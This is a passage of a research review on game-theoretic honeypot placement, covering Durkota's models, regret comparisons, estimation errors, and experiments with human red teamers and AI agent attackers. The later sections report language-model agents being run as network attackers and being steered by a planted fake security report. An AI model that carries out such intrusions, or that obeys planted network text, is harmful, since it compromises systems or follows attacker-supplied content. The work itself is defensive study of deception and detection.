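The faster methods reached their limits on a TV network with eight host types, up to three extra hosts and up to three honeypots. Durkota counts 585 possible networks and 585 placements for this game, but this counts different orderings of the same hosts separately. If order is ignored, there are 165 of each.

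Listing the attacker's policies usually takes longer than solving the game afterwards. In the GameSec experiments on commitment with signals, listing took 91 percent of the running time on business networks and 80 percent on chains. It took 4 percent on unstructured networks, because the rule for ordering separate targets gives the candidate policies directly.

A larger game can also be quicker to solve. The single-oracle method on the original payoffs, which adds attack policies as needed, solved a game with three honeypots in three rounds. With one honeypot on the same network, it needed more than five rounds, and by then it had added too many policies to finish in time.

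### How much the faster methods lose

The experiments compare plans by their relative regret, which is the extra loss from a plan as a share of the loss under the best plan:

$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{\text{loss under this plan} - \text{loss under the best plan}}{\text{loss under the best plan}}$$

If the best plan loses 200 and another plan loses 250, the other plan has a relative regret of 25 percent.

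Durkota and colleagues examined one business network in detail. It has five host types, five real hosts and two honeypots, and the attacker thinks 15 networks are equally likely. They didn't find the exact optimum, but they calculated that no plan could give the defender more than −643. The last column, worked out from their figures, compares each plan with this bound.

| Method | Defender's payoff | Running time (seconds) | Regret at most |
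|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment with signals | −645 | 3.2 | 0.3% |
| Single oracle on the original payoffs | −654 | 6,027 | 1.7% |
| Zero-sum version 4 | −656 | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Zero-sum version 2 | −665 | 1.5 | 3.4% |
| Zero-sum version 3 | −676 | 1.3 | 5.1% |
| Zero-sum version 1 | −689 | 1.3 | 7.2% |
| Treating the attacker as fully informed | −699 | 1.4 | 8.7% |

Commitment with signals came within 2 of the bound in about three seconds. The single oracle took an hour and forty minutes and gave a slightly worse result. Fake databases are the most expensive honeypots in the game. The defender bought them 74 percent of the time in zero-sum version 2, which leaves out the price of honeypots, compared with 43 percent under commitment with signals.

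The plan for a fully informed attacker follows a rule simple enough for an administrator to apply without a computer. One honeypot always imitates the server. The other imitates a workstation if the attacker can reach the database only through the server and that type of workstation, and otherwise it imitates the database. On this network, the rule is at most 8.7 percent worse than the best possible plan.

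The zero-sum versions do better when the players' private costs are small. Over 300 random games of each kind, Durkota and colleagues compared the regret of version 4 with the average size of the two payoffs' sum, which would be zero in a zero-sum game. They report a regret of at most 6 percent when that average is 250. In an earlier version of the paper, they mention a zero-sum plan with a regret of only 0.13 percent, so a single figure from one network is weak evidence of how well the method works.

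Durkota's thesis has the broadest comparison, with 219 games on the five kinds of network. Commitment with signals matched the exact program in 88 percent of the games. Treating the attacker as fully informed had an average regret of 1 to 3 percent on every kind of network except the unstructured one.

Durkota also tested three simple rules that ignore how the attacker will react: imitating host types at random, imitating only the most valuable type, and imitating types in proportion to their value. The rules' average regret was about 56 percent. In the first 2015 paper, random placement also led to roughly twice the loss of the best placement.

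These results are good evidence that the attacker's routes matter, but they don't show that a company needs a game-solving program. None of the three rules uses the attack graph. An experienced administrator would probably notice that every route passes through the server, but the experiments don't include a rule that uses this information.

The comparison in the thesis also includes only games that every method solved within two hours. It therefore leaves out about half of the games, mostly the larger ones, for which a defender would need the faster methods. The GameSec paper avoids this problem by measuring regret against the upper bound, which is available for some games that the exact program can't solve.

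### Choke points and valuable hosts

In the example with the database and ten PCs, the choke point was also the only valuable host. Durkota and colleagues studied a business network where the choke point is a server worth 2,500, and attacks go through it to reach a database worth 5,000. The table shows the best placements when each honeypot costs 2 percent of the value of the host it imitates.

| Honeypots | Server | VPN | Database | Workstations |
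|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The paper labels the last case as five honeypots, but the numbers add up to six.)

The first honeypot imitates the server, although the database is worth twice as much. To see why, suppose the attacker must capture the server before the database and every attack on a real host works. A fake server stops half of the attacks before the attacker gains anything, so the expected loss is 1/2 × 7,500 = 3,750. With a fake database, the attacker always captures the server first and then has a 1/2 chance of reaching the real database, so the expected loss is 2,500 + 1/2 × 5,000 = 5,000.

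The advantage disappears if there is a way around the server. Suppose the attacker can also reach the database through a VPN gateway worth 2,000. With a fake server, the attacker takes the gateway and the database safely and tries the server last. The expected loss is 2,000 + 5,000 + 1/2 × 2,500 = 8,250. With a fake database, the attacker takes the server and the gateway first, and the expected loss is 2,500 + 2,000 + 1/2 × 5,000 = 7,000, so the first honeypot should imitate the database.

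Two findings by Durkota and colleagues seem to conflict. In the business network, honeypots should imitate the choke points first and the database third. But the thesis summarises the same research by saying that a defender with few honeypots should imitate the target, and one with more should imitate the choke points. Both can be right, and the number of ways into the network may explain the difference. If there are two, a defender who protects one choke point with a single honeypot just sends the attacker to the other.

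### How many honeypots to buy

Honeypots can work well together even when each does little alone. Suppose a target is worth 1,000 and the attacker can reach it through host A or host B, neither of which has any value. Attacks are free and always work on real hosts. A honeypot imitating A saves nothing by itself, because the attacker goes through B, and the reverse is true for one imitating B. With both honeypots, half of all attacks end at the first step, and the defender saves 500 on average, before the cost of the honeypots.

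Now suppose a fake A and a fake B cost 30 each and a fake target costs 130, as in the case study of the television company. A defender who can place one honeypot should imitate the target, for a total loss of 500 + 130 = 630. A defender who can place two should imitate A and B, for a total loss of 500 + 60 = 560, so the best pair doesn't include the best single honeypot. If a convincing fake target cost 400, the best single honeypot would save only 100 and the best pair would save 440.

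Durkota reports that two honeypots help the defender more than twice as much as one on every kind of network except the unstructured one. His figures don't support this, because they divide the reduction in loss by the loss with honeypots. That loss shrinks as the defender adds honeypots, so the percentage grows faster than the reduction itself. The last column converts his averages into the approximate share of the original loss that the defender avoids.

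| Network | Extra loss without honeypots, compared with using up to 1, 2 or 3 | Approximate share of the original loss saved with 1, 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 53%, 118%, 185% | 35%, 54%, 65% |
| Chain | 88%, 171%, 233% | 47%, 63%, 70% |
| Local | 49%, 120%, 186% | 33%, 55%, 65% |
| TV | 91%, 218%, 364% | 48%, 69%, 78% |
| Unstructured | 683%, 1,083%, 1,184% | 87%, 92%, 92% |

On the business network, the first honeypot saves about 35 percent of the original loss and the second about another 19 percent. The second saves less than the first on all five kinds of network. Even by Durkota's measure, the chain is an exception, since 171 is less than twice 88. Two honeypots can be worth more than twice as much as one, as the example with A and B shows, but they usually aren't in the experiments.

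The best number of honeypots depends mainly on their price. For the business network in the first 2015 paper, the best number was six when a honeypot cost 2 percent of the value of the host it imitated, and nine at 1 percent. In a smaller business network in the thesis, the defender bought 4.6 honeypots on average at a price of 10 percent and 11.5 at 2 percent.

That last network has at most four real hosts, so the defender would run about three fakes for every real one. The result depends on the price of a fake, which nobody measured. In the television company's case, a fake of the main target costs 13 percent of the target's value.

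A larger budget can also lead the defender to choose different types of honeypot. In the same small network, at a price of 10 percent, a defender who could buy three honeypots instead of two spent less and was better protected. The probability of using a fake server rose from 0.51 to 0.73, while the probability of using a fake database, which costs twice as much, fell from 0.37 to 0.02. A company that buys two honeypots this year and a third next year may therefore end up with a worse set than one that plans for three from the start.

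### The television company

The most realistic simulated network comes from exercises that the Swedish Defence Research Agency held in 2012. The organisers deliberately left the network's machines open to attack. Durkota and colleagues simplified the network by treating whole subnetworks as single host types and keeping only a few of the vulnerabilities. The resulting attack graph has 61 actions and 102 facts.

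The attacker wants to control the studio computer, which is worth 1,000. It can start by luring the user of any other PC to a malicious website. Attack steps cost between 5 and 10 and succeed 70 percent of the time on average. The attacker knows the routers, the mail server, the web server and the studio computer. It also knows that the network contains two of six other machines, but not which two. There are therefore 15 possible networks, although the article says 35.

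With two honeypots, the defender makes both of them imitate the studio computer, despite the price of 130 each. With three, the defender mixes two placements:

- With probability 0.75, the fakes imitate an inner firewall, the studio computer and a PC called adtv.
- With probability 0.25, they imitate the firewall, a gateway and another PC.

If a fake router costs 30, the same as a fake PC, the three honeypots cost 165 on average, compared with 260 for the two fake studio computers. The defender's expected payoff with three honeypots is −412, so attacks account for about 247 of the loss.

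The attacker attacks adtv only when a fake one is beside it. Durkota and colleagues explain that a single adtv looks "too good to be true".

This result was calculated for a perfectly informed attacker, without observing real intruders. A single adtv deters an attacker only if the attacker knows how the defender would have protected hypothetical networks. An intruder who attacks the easiest machine would find the real adtv unprotected a quarter of the time.

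### What happens when the estimates are wrong

A defender can only estimate the costs, probabilities and values in an attack graph. To test how much inaccurate estimates matter, Durkota and colleagues had the defender choose a plan using a graph with random errors, then calculated the defender's loss against an attacker who knew the true numbers.

In the thesis, Durkota used zero-sum version 4 for this test. An error of up to 20 percent in the success probabilities increased the defender's loss by about 25 percent. The same error in the costs of attack steps or the values of hosts increased it by only about 5 percent. (The GameSec paper gives the same figures, but its notation suggests that the 25 percent might refer to errors in all the inputs at once.)

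The errors in probabilities are not the same size as those in costs and values. An error of 20 percent means up to 0.2 for a probability, so a true value of 0.7 could become anything from 0.5 to 0.9. For a cost or value, it means up to a fifth of the original number. Errors in costs also matter less because a typical attack step costs 50, while a database is worth 5,000. If exploits were much more expensive, their cost would probably matter more.

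Errors of 0.2 in the probabilities are easy to make. The preset values for MulVAL graphs are 0.2 or 0.3 apart, so choosing a neighbouring category by mistake causes an error of at least 0.2. Even so, an increase of 25 percent is less than half the average regret of the three simple rules. In the model, a plan that uses the attack graph with rough probabilities is therefore likely to do better than a rule that ignores the graph.

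Plans for a fully informed attacker seem less sensitive to input errors. In the first 2015 paper, Durkota and colleagues introduced errors of up to 30 percent in probabilities, values and costs at once, and the regret with six honeypots was 17 percent. When they changed one input at a time by up to 95 percent, the regret reached 0.8 for probabilities and 0.3 for values but stayed below 0.002 for costs.

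The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the first paper divides the extra loss by the loss the defender expected, not by the loss under the best plan, and uses different random draws. The results may also differ because a single fixed placement often remains the best one after a small change in the numbers, while a mixed strategy that keeps the attacker indifferent between two routes depends on exact probabilities, so a small error can send the attacker down the wrong route.

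Both tests leave the structure of the graph unchanged. The defender may misjudge how likely an exploit is to work, but it never overlooks a vulnerability or a connection between two machines. Overlooking a route could matter more than the errors tested, because a honeypot at a choke point is of little use if the attacker can go around it.

### What happens when the attacker knows more than expected

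A plan that exploits the attacker's uncertainty can backfire if the attacker knows the real network. Durkota measured the extra loss from using the wrong plan against each type of attacker. The first column of figures shows how much more the defender loses against an uncertain attacker by using the plan made for a fully informed attacker instead of the deceptive one. The next column shows how much more the defender loses with the deceptive plan if the attacker is fully informed. The last column is calculated from these figures.

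| Network | Cost of not deceiving an uncertain attacker | Cost of trying to deceive an informed attacker | Deceive if the chance that the attacker is uncertain is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 2.95% | 9.07% | 67% |
| Chain | 2.87% | 9.46% | 70% |
| Local | 2.94% | 9.08% | 68% |
| TV | 1.01% | 2.84% | 64% |
| Unstructured | 100.69% | 515.21% | 80% |

Durkota concludes that the defender should use the deceptive plan if the chance that the attacker is uncertain is higher than 1/3. That doesn't fit his figures. Let $q$ be this chance, and set the loss from the deceptive plan against an uncertain attacker to 1. With rounded figures of 3 and 9 percent, the deceptive plan loses $1 + 0.09(1-q)$ on average. The fully-informed plan loses 1.03, if we assume that it does equally well against both kinds of attacker. The deceptive plan is better when

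$$0.09(1-q) < 0.03 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \tfrac23$$

One third is the highest acceptable chance that the attacker is informed, so Durkota probably swapped the informed and uninformed cases. If the 9 percent were the extra loss compared with the fully informed plan, the threshold would be even higher, at 3/4.

The assumption about the fully-informed plan could be slightly wrong. The plan's placements sometimes make two networks look the same by accident, so an informed attacker may do somewhat more damage against it than an uncertain attacker would. That would lower the threshold, but it would fall to 1/3 only if the plan's extra loss rose from 3 percent to 7.5 percent when the attacker is informed.

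For most of these networks, deception offers a gain of about 3 percent and risks a larger loss. The gain is also much smaller than the 25 percent loss that errors in the probabilities can cause. Deception helped more in the GameSec case, where the fully informed plan lost about 8 percent more than the plan from commitment with signals. A defender would have to calculate the gain for its own network and would need good reason to believe that the attacker has no inside information.

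### Why unstructured networks give extreme results

Results on the unstructured networks differ from those on the other networks in almost every test. The fully-informed plan has a regret of about 100 percent on them, compared with 3 percent or less elsewhere, and misjudging the attacker's knowledge leads to a regret of over 500 percent. Zero-sum version 4, the best zero-sum version on the other networks, also does badly here. It gives the defender credit for making attacks expensive, which works well when the attacker needs many steps but not when one step is enough.

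The regret percentages are large partly because regret is divided by the defender's loss under the best plan, which is often close to zero because these networks have no host as valuable as a database. If the defender loses 10 under the best plan and 60 under another, the regret is 500 percent, but the difference is only 50. Durkota had to leave out 9 of the 144 games because the defender lost nothing in them, and calculating the regret would have meant dividing by zero.

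When all of a company's services face the internet directly, there is no choke point, so a honeypot can't protect a more valuable host behind it. The attacker only chooses which targets to try, in what order, and when to stop, and these choices depend heavily on what it believes about the honeypots. Such a company should therefore not rely on the averages from the business, chain, local and TV networks.

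## Experiments with human and AI attackers

The attacker in the honeypot game knows how the defender chooses placements, calculates every probability correctly and always follows the best plan. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on security professionals and, since 2025, on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out the steps of an attack. Only one of the experiments below uses the honeypot game itself.

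### A survey of 45 people

In their 2016 article, Durkota and colleagues compared their computed defence with the choices of 45 people. The respondents came from a four-day seminar on malware forensics, a research group on multi-agent technology at the Czech Technical University in Prague, and computer security companies. Durkota and colleagues presented the survey as a competition so that people would try to do well.

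The experiments used the earlier example with three possible networks, in which type B hosts are easier to break into than type A hosts. The target was worth 1,000, the attacker lost 200 if detected, and honeypots and attack steps were free.

The defender also seems to have earned 100 for catching the attacker, although the article doesn't mention it. If the defender picks each possible placement with equal probability and the attacker responds optimally, the defender's average payoff is −317 with this bonus and −367 without it. The article reports −317.

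Durkota and colleagues sorted the defences into five clusters and a group of outliers. The last column gives the average payoff against an attacker who responds as well as possible.

| Defence | Share of respondents | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the computed solution | 15% | −236 |
| Both honeypots imitate type B | 15% | −255 |
| Best placement for each network separately | 26% | −267 |
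| Usually one honeypot of each type | 26% | −292 |
| Same totals in every network | 11% | −343 |
| Outliers | 13% | −334 |

The shares add up to 106 percent, which may be because some defences were counted twice. The researchers picked the cluster centres by hand and counted a defence as part of a cluster if it was close enough to the centre.

A quarter of the respondents used the simple method from the simulations, protecting each network as if the attacker already knew which one it was. The respondents who made all three networks look the same did worst of the five clusters. They completely hid which network was real, but this required every honeypot to imitate type A in the network where both real hosts were the vulnerable type B.

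### Weak attackers change the ranking

The respondents also chose attacks. Durkota and colleagues averaged these into one mixed strategy and tested several defences against it.

| Defence | Against the best response | Against the average human attack |
|---|---|---|
| Computed solution | −207 | −189 |
| Average human defence | −262 | −164 |
| Uniform random placement | −317 | −162 |
| Fitted to the human attacks | −302 | −111 |

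The computed solution is the best defence against a perfect attacker and the worst of the four against the average human attack. (The article's text says that the average human defence has a "lower" payoff than the computed one against human attackers, but its table shows a higher one.)

Uniform random placement did just as well as the respondents' placements, so the result doesn't show that they were skilled defenders. It is better explained by their poor attacks, which on average did about half the damage of the best response against random placement. The computed solution gives up some protection against bad attacks to guard against good ones, which the respondents rarely made.

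The averaged human defence also looks better than most of the individual defences it combines. It scored −262 against a best response, while individual respondents scored −285 on average. Averaging 45 people's choices produces a random mixture, which is harder to exploit than one person's habits.

The fitted defence scores 78 better than the computed solution against the average human attack but 95 worse against a perfect attacker. If every attacker is either perfect or like the average respondent, the fitted defence is better when more than 95/(95 + 78), or about 55 percent, are like the respondents. This estimate favours the fitted defence, since Durkota and colleagues tested it on the same attacks they fitted it to. They ran a million simulations for each pair of strategies, which removes most of the chance variation in the scores, but the human attacks still come from only 45 people,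 who may not represent real intruders.

### Red teamers on a network with decoys

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa study, an experiment with 123 red teamers. Red teamers are professionals who attack an organisation's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. These answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them failed.

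The researchers also told about half of each group that the network might contain deception, which gave four groups of 28 to 35 people. The table shows averages per participant for two measures of progress. The first is the number of alerts that an intrusion detection system would have raised for EternalBlue, a well-known exploit, against real machines.

| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
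|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EternalBlue alerts** | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| **Successful exploits reported** | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Participants who faced no decoys aimed commands at an average of 32 real machines, compared with 23 for those who faced decoys. There was evidence that 13 of the 63 participants without decoys stole valuable files, compared with 6 of the 60 with decoys. This difference is large but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

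The study also partly supports the assumption that attackers choose blindly between real hosts and decoys. Half the machines on the network were decoys, and 52 percent of the commands that included a machine's address contained a decoy's address. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

Unlike the attacker in the game, who never tries the same action twice, participants who faced decoys without a warning kept retrying exploits that had failed. Screen recordings showed 3,015 failure messages for EternalBlue in this group and about 1,100 in each of the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that people who don't suspect a decoy blame failed exploits on themselves or their tools.

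Touching a decoy didn't end the attack in this study, as it does in the game, so the detection results don't apply directly to the game. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine, so under the game's rule none of them would have captured anything. But a single packet was enough to set off an alert, and participants had to scan the network to find out what was on it. The attacker in the game learns the number of hosts of each type without that risk.

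A defender who ignored scans and reacted only to login attempts on decoys would have caught fewer people. Among participants who faced decoys, 22 of the 30 who were not warned tried to log in to one, compared with 11 of the 30 who were warned.

### What the warning changed

The warning didn't help participants get past the decoys. Those who faced decoys and had a warning made the least progress. On average, they touched a decoy after 12 minutes and chose 3.4 decoys as targets in a common attack tool, compared with 21 minutes and 1.7 decoys for those without a warning. Some of them went looking for the deception. The participant who identified decoys wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

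Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. This suits a Stackelberg defender, who doesn't rely on keeping the strategy secret. But the participants learned only that deception was possible, which gave them reason to worry without showing them which targets were safer. The attacker in the game knows the defender's whole strategy and can use the exact odds of a decoy to choose safer targets.

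The warning had no statistically significant effect when the network had no decoys, even though some participants blamed decoys for their failures. A false warning therefore hasn't been shown to work as a substitute for real decoys.

The article leaves out comparisons that were not significant, so it is hard to judge how many of the reported effects arose by chance. At least one p-value is also wrong. The article reports 0.0034, but the test statistic gives 0.034. The participants risked nothing and had only one day, while more than half of them said that a typical job takes a week or more.

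### AI agents in test networks

Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025), in *Perry*, had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attack an emulated network ten times without decoys and ten times under each of three decoy defences. It stole data in two of the ten runs without decoys and in none of the 30 with them. If decoys made no difference, both successes would fall in the group without decoys about 6 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the decoys protected the network.

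The distribution of the agent's commands is more informative. Between 88 and 92 percent of them went to decoys, though this share doesn't measure how often the agent chose a decoy, because an agent that gets stuck on one can send it hundreds of commands.

Newer models attack much more effectively. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) summarises Tracebit's tests of ten models. Tracebit sells canaries, which are fake credentials or other resources that raise an alarm when someone uses them. In 951 runs on a test account in Amazon's cloud, the agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9 percent of the runs in which the agent compromised the account, a canary raised an alarm first, typically eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. In November 2026, Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reported that ARTEX, an AI attack program, touched a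 canary in all 59 runs.

These detection rates are high, but in the game, contact with a honeypot ends the attack. With an eight-minute warning, the defender still has to notice the alarm and shut the attacker out in that time. Singer and colleagues show how much this matters with a scripted attacker that follows each route as far as it can. Across five networks, it achieved 93 percent of its goals on average without decoys and 90 percent with ten honeypots and 50 fake credentials. When the defender also monitored activity inside each machine closely enough to notice the contacts, the attacker's average fell to 15 percent.

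An automatic response can be fast enough to block an attacker's next request. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, connected a honeypot to a program that blocks whoever logs in to it. In a single test, the program refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the login starting, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests.

### Bait on the route and bait beside it

The simulations favoured honeypots at choke points, and Ghifiardi's experiments with small language models also suggest placing them there. In the first experiment, Ghifiardi deliberately left a real access key readable on one page of a test server and put decoys elsewhere. The agent read the real key and took the protected records in six requests, without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi tested two decoy arrangements only once each, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen.

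Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been. The next experiment compared three versions of the server in 20 runs each, with a different small model:

| Server | Runs in which the agent took the records | Runs in which the defender blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Reveals no key | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals a fake key | 0 | 19 |

The agent almost always took the fake key when it lay on the only promising route. But removing the real key was enough to protect the records, and the fake key added only detection. Tests that compare decoys with an unprotected network can't separate these two effects. This server had only one weakness. Detection would be more useful on a network with a second one, because an agent that was detected and blocked couldn't go on to find it.

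Ghifiardi also challenged the assumption that a honeypot has no legitimate users. In one test, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake key it found and was blocked. In another, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and left it alone. If companies give AI agents access to their networks, some contacts with honeypots may be false alarms, which the game does not model.

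### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

The game assumes that an attacker who recognises a honeypot avoids it. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption for AI attackers. Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, showed 21 language models 174 samples of files and web traffic, some with traps, and asked what they would attack. The models chose traps 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for 47 people in an earlier study.

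When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73 percent of the time. Models that identified more traps were not noticeably better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion of 98 percent of the traps and attacked 73 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick voiced suspicion of 10 percent and attacked 68 percent.

In the earlier study, people chose real weaknesses 22 percent less often when there were traps nearby. The models showed no significant change and often chose both the trap and the real weakness. In the honeypot game, choosing both would be a good plan only if the agent took the real target before touching the trap.

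The models answered each question in a single step, without tools, and faced no penalty for choosing a trap. hrbrmstr (2026) notes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that the results seem to conflict with Tracebit's, where a warning about decoys sharply reduced the agents' success. But the two experiments measure different things, and a warned agent could touch as many decoys as an unwarned one and still achieve less, as the red teamers did. Nobody has yet given the same agents both tasks, with and without a warning, which would settle the question.

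*Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) notes that a defender can't put the warning in the agent's instructions, because the attacker writes them. But a defender can plant information on the network. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), agents found a fake security report that described real targets as canaries. For four of the seven models tested, the number of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40.

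This is the clearest evidence that beliefs about decoys can steer AI agents away from real targets, as the deceptive strategies in the game are meant to do. However, the agents got those beliefs by trusting a report, whereas the attacker in the game works out the odds from the number of hosts and the defender's known strategy. An attacker who knew that the defender planted such reports would ignore them.

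The effect also depends on the model. When Tracebit combined nine kinds of deception, these four models reached no objectives in 40 runs, but OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one in 8 of 10 runs. Tracebit reports that more capable models are harder to deceive.

### Whether attackers learn

Durkota and colleagues argue that attackers would learn from experience and move from the weak attacks in the survey towards the best response. They suggest starting with the average human defence and switching to the computed one as attackers adapt. By their scores, the human defence gains 25 against the average human attack and loses 55 against a perfect one, so the defender should switch once fewer than about 69 percent of attackers behave like the survey respondents.

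The argument is plausible, but the survey has no data on learning, and the study it cites in support tested the accuracy of an attack graph tool. The defender would also have to notice the change in time, and it is least likely to observe the intruders who succeed. If attackers adapt before the defender does, starting with the computed defence is safer.

The other experiments provide evidence about attackers who receive knowledge from outside. Singer and colleagues tested several scripted attackers, including one that already knew the layout of the network. On a network modelled on the one in the 2017 Equifax data breach, decoys delayed this attacker by only 2.5 percent, compared with 49 percent for an attacker without that knowledge. The informed attacker touched decoys only after it had stolen all the data. In a different network, false information about the layout slowed the informed attacker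 by about 55 percent, so defenders can also exploit an attacker's reliance on prior knowledge.

AI attackers may learn abruptly. The agents tested by Cordeiro and colleagues became far better at recognising honeypots as soon as their instructions described the known signs. One attacker's experience could reach every other attacker through a similar change to a text file. A defender who plans to switch strategies as attackers improve might then have no transition period.

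Within a single attack, some agents learned very little. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, the defender blocked three agents when they first used a fake key, and minutes later some of them were still trying the key.

### Assumptions without a direct test

None of these experiments tests whether attackers find the best policy in an AND/OR graph. In the survey, the attacker only had to choose between two types of host and decide whether to continue. A direct test would give people or AI agents a network with known costs and success probabilities, record the order in which they try the steps, and compare it with the computed policy. For alternatives that carry no honeypot risk, the ratio rule from the theory predicts that attackers start with the one that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost.

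The attacker's choice to stop is also largely untested. In the game, a high enough penalty for detection, or enough honeypots, will deter an attacker. The red teamers had a full day for the exercise and no reason to stop early. Some of the AI agents gave up after reading the fake security report, because they believed there was nothing real to attack and not because they weighed the risk of getting caught. It isn't clear what a penalty would mean for an AI agent, so the relevant penalty may be the one faced by the person who runs it.

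There is little evidence on placement either. The Tularosa study and most of the AI experiments compare a network with decoys to one without them. Singer and colleagues did move decoys to a more critical part of a network, which, combined with false information about the layout, slowed the informed attacker by a factor of 3.2. But the attacker was a script, and they chose the new positions by hand. Someone considering the game would most need to know whether its computed placement works better than an experienced administrator's choice. An experiment could test this by comparing the two with the same number of honeypots and with people or AI agents as attackers.

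## Evidence from real networks

To use a honeypot game, a company needs an attack graph that matches the routes intruders take, and a program that can solve the game on a network of its size. In a Swedish test with human attackers, graphs from MulVAL predicted break-ins poorly. Programs can place honeypots on very large graphs, but these graphs are a simpler type and the attackers are simulated.

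### A test against two teams of attackers

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's output with the results of an exercise in November 2012. They monitored 199 virtual machines in the networks of eight fictitious organisations. Scripts simulated office workers who opened every attachment and clicked every link they received.

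Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden in the networks. They used only publicly available tools and exploits, made 134 recorded attempts to break in, and took full control of 40 machines.

Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL the firewall rules and network layout from the configuration files, and a list of flaws from the commercial scanner Nexpose. MulVAL then computed which machines an outsider could fully control.

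| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers took full control | Attackers did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible** | 6 | 74 |
| **Impossible** | 34 | 85 |

The attackers compromised 8 percent of the machines in the "possible" group and 29 percent of those in the "impossible" group. MulVAL's prediction was correct for 91 of the 199 machines, or 46 percent, while predicting that every machine was safe would have been correct for 80 percent.

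### Where the errors came from

On all 34 machines that MulVAL wrongly classified as impossible to compromise, the attackers used a flaw that the scanner had missed. But when Sommestad and Sandström added these flaws by hand, MulVAL classified only 7 of the 34 correctly. For the other 27, it predicted that an attacker could run code, but only with an ordinary user's rights. In MulVAL's rules, an exploit over the network never gives full control by itself, but these exploits did.

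With both errors corrected, MulVAL found routes to all 40 machines (the article's conclusion says all but one). It also found routes to all 40 when Sommestad and Sandström counted any level of access as a success, but then it marked the vast majority of the other machines as possible to compromise too. A graph like this can list possible attacks, but it hardly helps predict which machines will be compromised.

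The results are harder to interpret for the 74 machines that MulVAL marked as possible targets but the attackers didn't compromise. The teams had only two days, and they rarely tried a reliable exploit from MulVAL's routes on these machines. More often they guessed passwords, sent malware by email or attacked web applications. With more time, they might have compromised some of the 74.

Sommestad and Sandström partly accept the objection that this was really a test of the scanner, but reply that researchers promote attack graphs because a program can build them from scanner data. They expect similar results from other attack graph tools, which need the same kind of input.

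The number of machines makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The attackers broke into 24 of the 40 machines through a single Windows flaw from 2008, and the scanner missed only seven different flaws that they used. The test shows that this scanner and this version of MulVAL worked badly together, but it is weaker evidence about attack graphs in general.

### Later work on accuracy

MulVAL had produced 495,360 unranked attack routes, far too many to read. Sommestad and Sandström suggested ranking the routes by likelihood and using an exploit's published severity rating to estimate the access it gives.

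*HAVE* (2026) addresses the scanner problem by checking conditions on each host and updating the probabilities in the graph. It can lower an exploit's probability if the host's protections would stop it, or raise the probability if the scanner underrated the exploit. The demonstration uses a five-node graph, so it shows how the calculation works but not how accurate it would be on a company network.

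*The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a program that simulates attacks on attack graphs, but does not test how well the program predicts real attacks. A fair test would need an attacker that follows the same policy in the simulator and on the test network, which is hard to arrange. The simulator treats false alarms as evenly spread over hosts and attack steps, but a more limited check found that they were unevenly spread and more common on users' machines.

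In *AEGIS* (2026), a language model generates attack routes for cyber defence exercises. Participants rated these routes almost exactly as believable as routes written by people. But defenders in an exercise see the traces of an attack, so their ratings don't show whether an intruder would have chosen the same route.

The success probabilities also depend on who is attacking. Holm and Helgeson, in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, ran automated attack programs for 1,700 hours on a test network. One program compromised 97 percent of the machines on average, another compromised 7 percent, and a third program compromised none. These figures cover whole attacks rather than single exploits, but they suggest that one set of probabilities can't describe every attacker.

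### What the errors mean for the game

A missed flaw is a larger error than those Durkota and colleagues simulated, because it gives a real attack step a probability of zero. It can also hide a whole attack route.

Errors can cancel out in the total risk and still lead to a bad placement. Suppose two routes, A and B, reach the machine that holds the target. The defender thinks route A works with probability 0.6 and doesn't know about route B. In fact, protections on the first machine reduce A's chance to 0.1, while B works with probability 0.5. The estimated risk is 0.6 and the true risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the estimate looks accurate.

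The defender puts one honeypot beside the first machine on route A, expecting to halve the risk to 0.3. If attempts carry no penalty, the attacker tries B first and A only if B fails, so the true risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The honeypot removes less than 5 percent of the true risk. A honeypot beside the machine where the routes meet would have halved both the estimated and the true risk.

When the attack graph may be incomplete, honeypots are therefore safer beside the target or beside a machine that every route must pass through. In the earlier database network, an overlooked way in would make a fake PC useless, but the attacker would still have to choose between the real database and the fake one. A honeypot that copies a real machine also copies any flaws the scanner missed.

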